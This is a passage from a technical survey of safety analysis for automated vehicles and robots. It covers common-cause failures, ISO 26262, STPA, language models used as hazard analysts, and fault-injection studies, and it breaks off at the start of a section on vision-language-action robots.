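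Under the framework, engineers should therefore keep a condition in the model if it affects several redundant channels, even if it affects each only weakly. If they have joint data, they can fit a distribution that preserves the relations between the variables. Otherwise they can add the common cause to a causal network, as in the fog example, though this works only for causes that somebody has thought of.

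### Beta-factor models

Engineers who cannot list every common cause often use a single number to represent them all. The beta-factor model, which comes from nuclear safety analysis in the 1970s, assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures have a cause that also disables its backup. The other failures are independent. For two identical channels, this gives approximately

P(both fail) = β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*².

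When failures are rare, the first term dominates, so β plays almost the same role as the correlation ρ. If each detector fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and β is 5%, both fail in about 51 of every million encounters, compared with 1 if their failures were independent.

The general safety standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β for hardware. Engineers score a design on factors such as physical separation, different technologies, separate maintenance and protection from the environment. The resulting β for sensors is about 1 to 10%. The fog example's 2.4% falls inside this range only by coincidence, because its numbers are invented. The checklist was not made for neural networks, and it contains no measurement of how often two trained networks miss the same pedestrian.

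The model's advantage is that even a rough β keeps an analyst from overstating reliability. If two channels each have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, assuming independence gives a system failure probability of 1 in 100 million, while β = 1% gives about 1 in a million.

The beta-factor model is weak because it treats common failures as a fixed share of all failures. In the fog example, β is about 0.024 at first. The improvement in clear weather almost halves the average miss rate, so the model with the same β now predicts about 14 double misses per million encounters, but the real number is still 25. A model that includes fog as an explicit cause predicts the correct number.

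The simple model can also be too pessimistic. It assumes that a common cause always disables every channel, so a third detector would bring almost no benefit. In fog, however, each detector still has a 95% chance of finding the pedestrian. Adding a third detector with the same miss rates would reduce the cases where all detectors miss from about 25 to 1.25 per million. Extended versions of the model add parameters for common causes that disable only some channels, but each parameter needs data on failures that are rare by design.

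### Dependent failures in ISO 26262

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. It recognises two kinds of dependent failure: common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. The standard builds two requirements on this distinction:

- Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between the elements can violate a safety requirement.
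- Independence means that no dependent failure of either kind can do so.

In the delivery vehicle, a camera network that runs too long can delay the brake controller, so the two programs lack freedom from interference. Developers can fix this by giving each program a fixed time slot on the computer. The programs are still not independent, because both stop if the computer loses power.

Independence matters most when developers want to divide a strict requirement between redundant elements. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. Through a procedure called decomposition, developers can split an ASIL D requirement between two elements, each developed to the less demanding rules of ASIL B. They can also combine C with A, or D with an element that needs only ordinary quality management. Each element must be able to meet the original safety requirement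 by itself, and the developers must show that the two are sufficiently independent. Because the levels grade the rigour of development, combining two ASIL B elements does not mean multiplying two failure probabilities.

Engineers use dependent failure analysis to support the claim that two elements are independent. They search the design for coupling factors, such as a shared power supply or clock, common input data, exposure to the same heat or vibration, and identical components or development tools. For each plausible factor, they describe how it could make both elements fail and what prevents or controls it. The analysis relies mainly on engineering judgement and does not require a measured correlation.

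For the delivery vehicle, this analysis would identify the shared computer, the common battery and the mud-prone panel, but it might not identify fog, because misses in fog are functional insufficiencies and fall under ISO 21448. A team could therefore show that the two detectors have no common malfunctions, divide an ASIL D requirement between them, and still get 25 times as many double misses as it expects.

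*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* traces part of the difficulty to ISO 26262, which expects developers to correct every error they find. But a perception system always retains some rare misses, and developers have to estimate how often they occur. BMW therefore analyses malfunctions and performance limits in one framework. A team that keeps the two analyses separate can get most of the same benefit by using one list of operating conditions for both and testing the redundant detectors together on the same encounters in fog. The same approach applies to a monitor and the component it checks, because they may share causes of failure.

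## Hazards that arise when no component has failed

The methods described so far start from a component that goes wrong, such as a computer that stops or a detector that misses a person. But some accidents happen even though every component did what its specification required.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, and its software had to shut them off as soon as sensors in the legs registered contact with the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not include it. To spread the load on the processor, the programmers let the landing software start early, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It shut off the engines 40 m above the surface.

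The gap in the requirements could count as a development fault in the broad sense used by Avižienis and colleagues, so arguably something did fail. Testing the legs, the sensors and the software against their specifications would not reveal that fault, because all three would pass.

### Tempe, March 2018

A test car from Uber's automated-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and its driving system had reported no sensor or system failures.

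The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact. The software then changed its classification of the pedestrian several times, alternating between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. By design, it discarded the record of earlier positions at each change, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It identified an emergency only 1.2 s before impact.

Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it designed the software to hold back braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The operator received no alert when the second began, and the car travelled about 19 m during the delay. By then, the braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

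The operator was looking down towards a phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor, so the crash is not a pure example of an accident without failure. But the one-second rule was safe only with an attentive operator, and a test of the software alone would have shown the software following the rule exactly.

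### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask which commands could be dangerous, in which situations, and why the system might give them. A broken part is only one of the possible reasons. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps:

1. Define losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For the delivery vehicle, one hazard is "the vehicle cannot stop before it reaches a road user". "Brake failure" does not qualify, because it is a cause of that state.
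2. Draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In the delivery vehicle, the planner commands the brake controller, which commands the brakes, and fusion supplies the planner with feedback about the road. Each controller has a control algorithm, which selects commands, and a process model, which is its stored picture of the situation.
3. Go through every command and identify the situations in which it would create a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
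4. Work out scenarios that explain each unsafe control action, and others in which a correct command has no effect, for example because the road is wet.

The third step uses four types of unsafe control action. For the planner's braking order, they might look like this:

| Type | Example in the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|
| Not given | The planner keeps its speed with a pedestrian in its path |
| Wrongly given | The planner brakes hard for a radar ghost while a van follows closely |
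| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner orders full braking when a pedestrian is 27 m away, although the vehicle needs 30 m |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner cancels braking because the camera has tilted and the pedestrian seems further away |

Leveson and Thomas state that these four types are provably complete, but the proof covers only the types, so analysts still have to think of the situations.

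### A braking order that comes too late

Suppose the delivery vehicle used to brake too often for obstacles that weren't there, so its developers changed the fusion step. Fusion now passes an obstacle to the planner as soon as both detectors report it. If only one does, fusion waits up to 0.6 s for the other, then passes the obstacle on anyway.

The analysts record an unsafe control action in which the planner orders full braking too late to stop for a pedestrian who steps out 36 m ahead. They then look for possible causes. The planner may have a slow computer, a faulty algorithm, or a process model that is out of date because feedback arrives late. The last possibility leads them to examine fusion.

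In the resulting scenario, the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The camera network reports the pedestrian at once. The radar detector takes 0.6 s longer to separate the pedestrian's echo from the van's, a delay within its specification. Fusion waits, and the planner's process model still shows a clear road. During the delay the vehicle travels 0.6 × 15 = 9 m, so the pedestrian is only 27 m away when the planner receives the detection. The planner orders full braking immediately, but the vehicle needs 30 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 5.5 m/s.

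Both detectors found the pedestrian within the time allowed, fusion applied its rule, and the planner responded at once. But the design sets no limit on the time between the first detection and the braking order, and no single component's specification would normally contain one. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar scenario for an aircraft's automatic brakes. If a filter delays the wheel-speed signal after touchdown, the brake controller may treat the aircraft as still airborne and not brake.

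Removing the wait would bring back the hard braking for ghosts. As a compromise, the planner could brake gently, at 2 m/s², when one detector reports an obstacle, and fully once fusion confirms it. The vehicle would travel 7.5 m before the brakes take hold and 8.6 m during 0.6 s of gentle braking, which would reduce its speed to 13.8 m/s. Its stopping distance would be

7.5 + 8.6 + 13.8²/(2 × 5) ≈ 35.2 m,

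just short of the pedestrian at 36 m. A ghost would then cause only a brief, mild slowdown if it disappears before the wait ends.

### What a fault tree finds in the same vehicle

The earlier fault tree had the top event "the vehicle does not brake for the pedestrian". It counts an encounter as safe if one detector misses the pedestrian and the other does not. With the new rule, each such miss delays braking by 0.6 s. If each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, exactly one detector misses in

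2 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.002

of encounters, or about 2,000 per million. The delay prevents the vehicle from stopping in time if the pedestrian appears between 30 and 39 m ahead. If a tenth of the encounters begin in that range, the vehicle fails to stop in time in about 200 of every million, nearly 100 times the tree's total of 2.1. Encounters like the one with the parked van, in which neither detector misses anyone, would add to this number.

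An analyst could include late braking in a fault tree by changing the top event to "the vehicle does not stop in time". The tree could then represent the waiting rule, but nothing in the method prompts the analyst to look for it. STPA provides that prompt by listing "too late" as a type of unsafe control action.

| Cause | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The shared computer stops | Shows that this contributes as much as double misses, if misses are independent | Lists it as one reason for a missing order |
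| Both detectors miss the pedestrian | Gives a probability, which is too low if the analyst leaves out fog | Lists it as wrong feedback, without a frequency |
| Fusion waits for agreement | Leaves it out, because the vehicle does brake | Finds it under "too late" |
| Mud covers both sensors | Includes it only if the analyst adds a common cause | May overlook it, because the control structure does not show where parts are mounted |

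Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are, which is the limitation in the bottom row.

Critics object that STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply in their handbook that it is a worst-case method, so engineers should try to prevent an unsafe command even if it is unlikely or a backup exists. They also argue that probabilities require random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. That argument is weak for a neural network because, as Pai pointed out, its inputs are random.

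The worst-case argument is better, especially early in a project, when nobody has failure rates. But developers with a long list of scenarios must still decide what to fix first. STPA lets them rank scenarios by the severity of the loss, which does not help when every scenario ends in a pedestrian's death. In that case, they can find each event with STPA and then estimate how often it occurs, as in the calculation for the waiting rule.

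### Driving networks and trained policies

The second step of STPA needs a control structure, which may not be visible in a single network. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analysis can begin with just one controller, one command and one controlled process, so analysts can start with a network that sends commands to the brakes. They can identify when its commands would be dangerous, but they cannot trace a late command to a waiting rule if the network has no separate fusion step.

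*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a motorway driving function whose separate perception, navigation and planning modules are trained together. It extends the control structure to include the inside of the network and five stages of its development, from scenario design to deployment, so developers' decisions can also be unsafe control actions.

The study lists six hazards and 14 representative unsafe control actions. In one, the developers leave weaving traffic at motorway ramps out of the training scenarios. In another, they optimise the network for efficient cruising at the expense of safe merging. In a third, which resembles the problem in the delivery vehicle, the system does not resolve a conflict between sensors at high speed. Possible causes include a fixed preference for one sensor and poor calibration.

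Kou and colleagues did their case study on paper, without testing whether the hazards occur in a real or simulated car, and left numerical analysis to future work. They say that traditional STPA would miss most of these unsafe actions because it covers only operation. Many teams have used STPA that way, but Leveson and Thomas recommend starting at the concept stage and also apply it to organisations. The division into modules is more original, but it helps only when the modules have recognisable tasks.

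SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, a single large network that turns camera images and verbal instructions into driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) analyses it with HARA, the hazard analysis and risk assessment used with ISO 26262. The analysis combines five functions, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, with nine driving situations, such as reversing or changing lanes. This identifies dangerous combinations, for example an instruction to reverse with a pedestrian behind the car, without requiring knowledge of the network's internal structure. The results become claims in a safety argument, and developers must then support those claims with evidence.

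Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, looked for causes by experiment. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The trained network, called a policy, turns sensor readings directly into flight commands. Because the policy has no visible control structure, the researchers divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They treated "avoid the obstacle" as the control action and flew the drone past a tree in increasing wind.

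| Wind speed | Flights that passed the tree successfully |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. Even in still air with one tree, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, although all 20 flights were counted as successes.

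Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training. Their own results contradict this, because the drone breached the minimum distance and they had defined such a breach as a hazard. Twenty flights are also too few to show that the drone is safe, since 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The researchers added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report how the retrained drone performed.

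### Language models as analysts

STPA also depends on who performs it, since one analyst may think of the parked van when another does not. The amount of work also grows quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per control action, and 320 scenarios. They therefore gave the third and fourth steps to GPT-4o, which is now an old language model.

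The model received the losses, the hazards and a diagram of the aircraft brake system from the handbook, and wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that in two earlier studies, about half or fewer of the outputs were correct.

The figure for scenarios is too high. The prompt also contained hazards from systems other than aircraft brakes, and the annotators accepted all 22 scenarios that concerned these, including one about a satellite that could not collect scientific data. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen its examples in training. Most importantly, the annotators judged only what the model wrote, so the experiment does not show how many dangers the model missed.

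In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to search more widely for hazards in an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 with the model's help. Some were useful, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, described missing solutions rather than dangerous states. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards. No independent experts assessed the results, and Hong and colleagues warn that developers without safety training may rely too much on the model and analyse the system superficially.

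In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), an automated form of STPA became less precise as the researchers added queries to extract more results. Further queries that checked these results removed some of the false ones.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore cannot skip a type, but it also draws the control structure, so the tool creates no entries for a controller that the model leaves out.

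Tetteh and colleagues tried models from five vendors, which listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Differences between the systems may explain part of that range. Disagreement between models is also hard to measure. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement when two models had only given the same controllers different names. Even comparing by shared words found far fewer matches than comparing by meaning.

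Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some cases, they write, only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. Blind tests like these are the most relevant kind, but the claim comes from the method's developers, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details. Kou and colleagues rate the cost of STPA as high and that of fault trees as low. To test language models in the same way, researchers would need unpublished accidents, since accounts of published ones may be in a model's training data.

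## Injecting faults into driving systems built from modules

Fault trees, causal networks and STPA all depend on what analysts already know about a system. Fault injection adds experiments in which engineers corrupt only one component and compare the outcome with fault-free runs, called golden runs. The method suits modular driving systems because the messages between perception, planning and control have known meanings.

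Each experiment involves six choices:

| Choice | Example in the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|
| Fault model: what goes wrong | A pedestrian disappears from the obstacle list |
| Place | The output of fusion |
| Time | When the pedestrian is 50 m ahead |
| Duration | 1 s |
| Workload: what the system is doing | Driving at 15 m/s on a dry, empty street |
| Outcome measure | Whether the vehicle hits the pedestrian |

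The vehicle needs 30 m to stop. If the pedestrian disappears from the list at 50 m, the vehicle can drive on for 20/15 ≈ 1.3 s and still stop in time, so a 1 s fault does no harm but a 1.5 s fault causes a collision. A 1 s fault also causes a collision if it begins when the pedestrian is 32 m away, because only 0.13 s is then available. An engineer who injected 1 s faults only at 50 m would wrongly conclude that the vehicle tolerates them.

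These times apply only in closed-loop operation. Suppose the engineer instead deletes the pedestrian from a recording of a human driver who starts braking 50 m from the pedestrian. After 1.5 s, the recorded vehicle is still 33 m away, so a braking order at that moment looks early enough. A vehicle that had not braked would be only 27.5 m away.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites two earlier findings about testing driving networks on recorded data. Codevilla and colleagues found that a network's errors on such data did not correlate with how well it drove. Haq and colleagues found that these offline tests gave more optimistic results than closed-loop simulation, where small errors can add up to a safety violation.

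### Choosing faults with DriveFI

Most faults have no effect at most moments, so finding the harmful ones by trial and error takes many tests. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) presented DriveFI, a tool that predicts which faults will be dangerous. In simulators, they tested two driving programs, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. Both versions are now old, but the method is still a useful example.

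DriveFI measures how close a vehicle is to danger by its safety potential,

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

where *d*_safe is the distance the vehicle can travel before it hits something and *d*_stop is its stopping distance. The vehicle is safe while δ is positive. Jha and colleagues calculate δ both forwards and sideways, and treat the edge of the lane as an obstacle.

With the half-second delay included in the delivery vehicle's stopping distance, δ is 20 m when a pedestrian is 50 m ahead and 2 m when the pedestrian is 32 m ahead. To bring δ to zero, a fault would have to raise the speed from 15 to 20 m/s in the first case, but only to 15.6 m/s in the second.

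A fault *f* is critical if it turns a positive safety potential into zero or less:

δ > 0 and δ_do(*f*) ≤ 0.

The second term is the safety potential after the fault, with the do-operator marking a forced value as in the causal networks above. DriveFI finds critical faults in five steps:

1. It runs a driving scenario without faults and records the software's variables in every scene. A scene corresponds to one camera frame.
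2. For each scene and each type of fault, it sets one variable to a false value in a Bayesian network. The network's arrows follow the data flow between the software modules, and it covers three successive moments.
3. The network predicts the vehicle's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later.
4. Equations of motion turn this prediction into a stopping distance, and from that into a safety potential.
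5. If the fault is critical, the tool injects it into a full simulation to check the prediction.

Jha and colleagues trained the network on simulated drives with and without random faults. They defined 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or the removal of an obstacle. Each Apollo scenario had 2,400 scenes and therefore 98,400 possible faults. At 9 minutes per simulation, trying them all would take 615 days per scenario.

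DriveFI searched three such scenarios and selected 561 faults in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of the faults (82%) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within 1 m of an obstacle or left its lane. Nearly all the hazards were accidents with a pedestrian. The hazards came from only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Typical critical moments were when the software first registered a pedestrian, when the car began to brake, and when it turned with no vehicle ahead to follow.

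The paper's claimed speed-up of 3,690 times compares the four hours spent selecting faults with exhaustive simulation of one scenario. Simulating the 561 selected faults took another 54 hours. Selection and simulation together took 58 hours, compared with 1,845 days for exhaustive simulation of three scenarios. This is a speed-up of about 760 times, not counting the runs needed for training.

The 82% measures how often the predictions were right, but not how many critical faults the network missed. Because the network predicts only one step ahead, about 0.13 s, it may miss faults whose effects build up slowly.

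### A throttle error at 33.5 m/s

In one of the paper's examples, all vehicles are travelling on a motorway at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h). The automated car is accelerating gently when a human driver moves into its lane, which reduces the safety potential from 20 m to 2 m. DriveFI then changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car accelerates, its safety potential becomes negative, and even maximum braking can no longer prevent a collision.

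The timing matters because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If we assume for illustration that the car can brake at 5 m/s², each extra 1 m/s adds about 6.7 m to its stopping distance, so an increase of 0.3 m/s uses up the remaining 2 m. Before the other driver changed lanes, the fault would have had to add nearly 3 m/s to do the same.

### How errors disappear

For comparison, Jha and colleagues made about 5,000 random injections over several weeks, and none caused a hazard. They included 2,400 experiments in which the researchers flipped bits in calculations on the graphics processor that ran NVIDIA's software. Only 1.9% of these changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering. The paper gives three reasons why random errors rarely do harm:

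- The software recalculates its output 60 to 100 times a second, so fresh sensor data soon replaces a wrong value.
- Filters combine new measurements with predictions from earlier ones, and the controller smooths sudden changes in its commands.
- Many scenes are harmless. A moment of full throttle on an empty road endangers nobody.

The car could also compensate after an error had affected its motion. When the researchers corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row in one scenario, the software later braked until the extra speed was gone. In other runs, 20 to 30 frames of full throttle (about 3 to 4 s at the study's 7.5 frames per second) caused a hazard because the car had too little room left.

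Redundancy also helped. DriveAV has a separate network that detects free road, and it tolerated missing obstacle and lane data better than Apollo, which had no such network.

The random bit flips also crashed or froze the software in 7.35% of cases. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle these failures, but their experiments did not test any. In the delivery vehicle, a stopped computer sends no braking orders. The absence of hazards therefore supports a claim about silent errors, but not about software crashes or freezes.

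### Lasting errors in a network's weights

Recomputation cannot remove an error that affects every calculation. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in openpilot by flipping two bits in the stored weights of its driving network and leaving them flipped while the car drove in a simulator.

Faults in randomly chosen bits caused no accidents. When the researchers selected bits for their effect on the predicted path, 21.5% of drives ended in a forward collision and 59% in a side collision. Activating the same faults in dangerous traffic situations raised these figures only slightly, to 24.5% and 61%. One reason may be that the error lasts until the car reaches a dangerous situation. The supposedly random activation times also fell in a part of the drive where the car was moving fast and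 close to the vehicle ahead.

The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits. If one pair in 1,000 caused accidents, there would be 53 million harmful pairs, yet 400 random trials would probably miss them all. The random result therefore doesn't show that the network is safe from an attacker who can choose the bits, though it is more relevant to cosmic radiation, which doesn't select weights by their importance. Common error-correcting memory also detects double flips but cannot repair them, so a vehicle that responds to the alarm need not keep using corrupted weights.

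### Hallucinations in perception

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, corrupt the message from perception to control, regardless of what might have caused the error. They call the false perception a hallucination. The approach suits functional insufficiencies because researchers can study what happens when a network misses a vehicle without knowing why it did.

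In their simulation, a car crosses a one-way street without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h, and a simple controller looks for a gap between them. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings without hallucinations and 9,661 with the injection program switched on. Crashes rose from slightly more than 1% of crossings to about 4%. The odds of a crash (crashes divided by crossings without one) changed as follows:

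| Hallucination | Odds of a crash compared with golden runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| Part of the field of view is blind | 4.9 times |
| Positions are rotated by a fixed angle | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong by a common factor | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

Rotating positions 25° to the right raised the odds of a crash sevenfold, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.29 s made no measurable difference, but 0.58 s tripled the odds. Crashes were less frequent than in the golden runs when the false information concerned the third vehicle. These effects depended heavily on the junction, so the ranking of hallucinations could change at another junction or with another controller.

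The design also makes the size of the effects hard to interpret. In the "permanent" condition, the program decided once, at the start of a run, whether to inject a hallucination for the whole run. The probability of injection ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged about 18%, so most of these runs contained no hallucination. The reported odds therefore probably understate the danger of a hallucination that is present.

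On average, the closest other vehicle was 8.62 m away in golden runs and 1.73 m closer in the permanent condition. But if only 18% of runs contained a hallucination, even a distance of zero in all of them would lower the average by about 1.6 m (0.18 × 8.62), so something else must also have differed between the two sets of runs. Until the researchers identify that difference, the distance results are weak evidence. The same difference may also have affected the crash odds.

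### Tests on real computers

A simulator on a powerful workstation may not reproduce the delays of a car's computer. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on the kind of computer a vehicle would carry, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and carries out its commands.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used such a set-up to test a driving system with separate perception, planning and control modules. Dropping 1% of camera frames had little effect. When 10% were dropped, the car still completed 94% of drives in which it followed another vehicle and 89% of drives through sharp turns, but only 55% of overtaking manoeuvres. They also flipped bits in the computer's calculations. Errors in control did the most damage and errors in perception the least, because a mistake made in a later module has fewer chances to be corrected before it reaches the wheels.

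FaultGene is a language model that writes fault-injection tests. It takes an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, and returns a scenario that includes the fault's effects. Yuan and Kurdahi corrected its output on 600 combinations of scenario and fault by comparing it with hand-made tests, then trained the model on the corrected versions. On 200 new combinations, about 89% of its tests for the modular system ran successfully, compared with 55% for a language model without this training.

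The generated tests reproduced the manoeuvres' order of difficulty more accurately than their success rates. With 10% of frames missing, they gave a success rate of 62% for overtaking instead of 55%. An engineer could use them to find sensitive manoeuvres, but should repeat the important ones with direct injection before relying on the success rates.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing a type of fault takes 10 minutes with FaultGene instead of 12 hours by hand, a speed-up of 72 times. Running the tests takes as long as before, so for 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, the total falls from 440 to 203 hours, a speed-up of only 2.16 times. Most of the remaining time is spent running tests, so a method that reduces the number of runs, like DriveFI's, would then save more.

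### Drones

Random faults did cause harm in an earlier study of drones. In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) flipped one bit per flight in a simulated drone's software. For each environment, they compared 100 fault-free flights with 300 flights with a fault. They also tested a monitor, a small neural network that had learned the normal relations between the software's variables. When the monitor detected an unusual change, the drone recalculated its control commands.

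| Environment | Successful golden runs | With one fault | With a fault and the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Few obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 95% |
| Many obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 84.7% |

Faults in planning and control were more harmful than most faults in perception. The drone stores obstacles in a three-dimensional grid of small cells. If an error marks one occupied cell as free, the occupied cells around it still show the obstacle. A wrong coordinate in the planned route has no such backup, so the drone may follow it until it meets an obstacle and has to replan. The collision check was one exception within perception, because errors there could cause a crash or unnecessary replanning.

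The drone study's results may differ from DriveFI's partly because an error in a car's throttle command disappears at the next calculation, while an error in a stored route can last much longer. The drone study also counted any failure to reach the destination, while DriveFI counted only near-collisions and lane departures. The monitor restored almost all of the lost success, though only against the kind of fault the researchers injected. They assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory, so the study did not cover lasting errors there.

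### From harmless random faults to resilience

Five thousand harmless injections are not enough to show that a driving system is resilient. The true hazard rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, and the result applies only to the faults and scenes tested. Across DriveFI's three Apollo scenarios, at least 460 of the 295,200 possible faults caused a hazard, or about 1 in 640. Choosing 5,000 of these faults at random would have produced about eight hazards on average. The actual random trials included many bit flips that never changed a module's output.

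The risk also varies widely around this average from scene to scene. The 68 critical scenes make up less than 1% of the total and allow 68 × 41 = 2,788 possible faults, at least one in six of which causes a hazard. Almost all the known risk is therefore in a small fraction of the drive, while more than 99% of the runs in a random campaign test other scenes.

Whether a rate of 1 in 640 is acceptable depends on how often faults occur. If each vehicle in a fleet suffers one random fault of this kind in 1,000 hours, it has a hazard about once in 640,000 hours. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year would then have about 47 hazards a year. DriveFI's 82% cannot replace the 1 in 640 in this calculation, because the tool selected its faults for being dangerous.

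The calculation assumes that faults occur at random times. This is reasonable for faults caused by radiation, but not for functional insufficiency. A camera network can miss a pedestrian only when one is there, which is often when a mistake matters. If it fails to recognise a man with a ladder, the error begins when he appears and may last for many frames. Injecting random bit flips tells engineers almost nothing about such errors. They need to inject misses of realistic length when pedestrians appear, and weight the results by how often such misses happen in real traffic.

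### Simulated faults and simulated roads

Researchers often choose injected values for convenience. DriveFI set some outputs to their maximum or minimum and doubled or halved others. It also flipped bits directly in calculations in progress, bypassing some of the masking that occurs in real hardware, so its results may exaggerate the effect of radiation.

Possenti and colleagues offer a more varied set of faults in an open-source toolkit with 94 routines for corrupting camera, LiDAR and radar data. Users can choose from four levels of severity and adjust the bursts of faulty frames. The routines imitate symptoms, such as a blurred image, without simulating their physical causes. The examples use recorded drives, which can show whether software detects a fault but not whether the vehicle recovers.

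Injecting one fault at a time also leaves the rest of the vehicle working normally, which can make a backup look better than it is, as in the fog example. According to Possenti and colleagues, earlier tools rarely combined faults. One exception, FADE, injects camera and LiDAR faults that share an environmental cause.

Simulations can also leave out hazards. In DriveFI's scenarios, no vehicle followed the automated car, so unnecessary hard braking could not cause a rear-end collision. Its equations of motion also left out skidding, slopes and weather. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that tests can create false confidence if driving safely is easier in the simulator than in reality, and that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to a physical vehicle.

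*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared software-only simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop tests, mixed reality and real-world driving. The first two simplified important aspects of sensing and vehicle dynamics. Mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements, made perception more realistic while keeping the tests safe and controlled. The study also found conditions under which failures in one kind of test did not appear in another. Engineers could therefore search for critical faults in simulation, where crashes hurt no one, and repeat a sample in mixed reality. The sample should include faults that seemed harmless in simulation, because repeating only the crashes would never reveal failures that the simulator misses.

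## Faults in robots controlled by a single large network

In robots that run on a vision-language-action model, one large network turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" directly into movements. Fault injection into a modular vehicle relies on messages that engineers can read, such as the obstacle list, and these robots have no such list.

### From images and words to movements

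Suppose the delivery vehicle has an arm that sets parcels on doorsteps, and a vision-language-action model controls the arm. A scene camera shows the whole arm and its surroundings, and a wrist camera next to the gripper shows the parcel up close. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A vision-language model encodes the images and the instruction as long lists of numbers. A second part, the action expert, turns these into a chunk of perhaps ten small movements. The arm carries out the first five, then the model calculates a new chunk from fresh images.

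These two parts correspond only loosely to perception and planning. Developers train the model to reproduce demonstrated movements. As in an end-to-end driving network, the numbers passed between the parts have no specified meaning.

Many models also receive proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joints and hand position. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), π0.5 receives these readings as text alongside the instruction, while GR00T N1 feeds them directly into the part of the network that outputs actions.

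A model may make little use of some of its inputs. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered seven aspects of robot tasks in simulation, and rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop in success rate. The models relied less on the instruction than expected, possibly because the images already suggested the task. To measure this dependence, engineers can corrupt an input, erase one kind of object from an image, or swap parts of the network, and check whether the robot's behavior changes.

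### Black and frozen cameras

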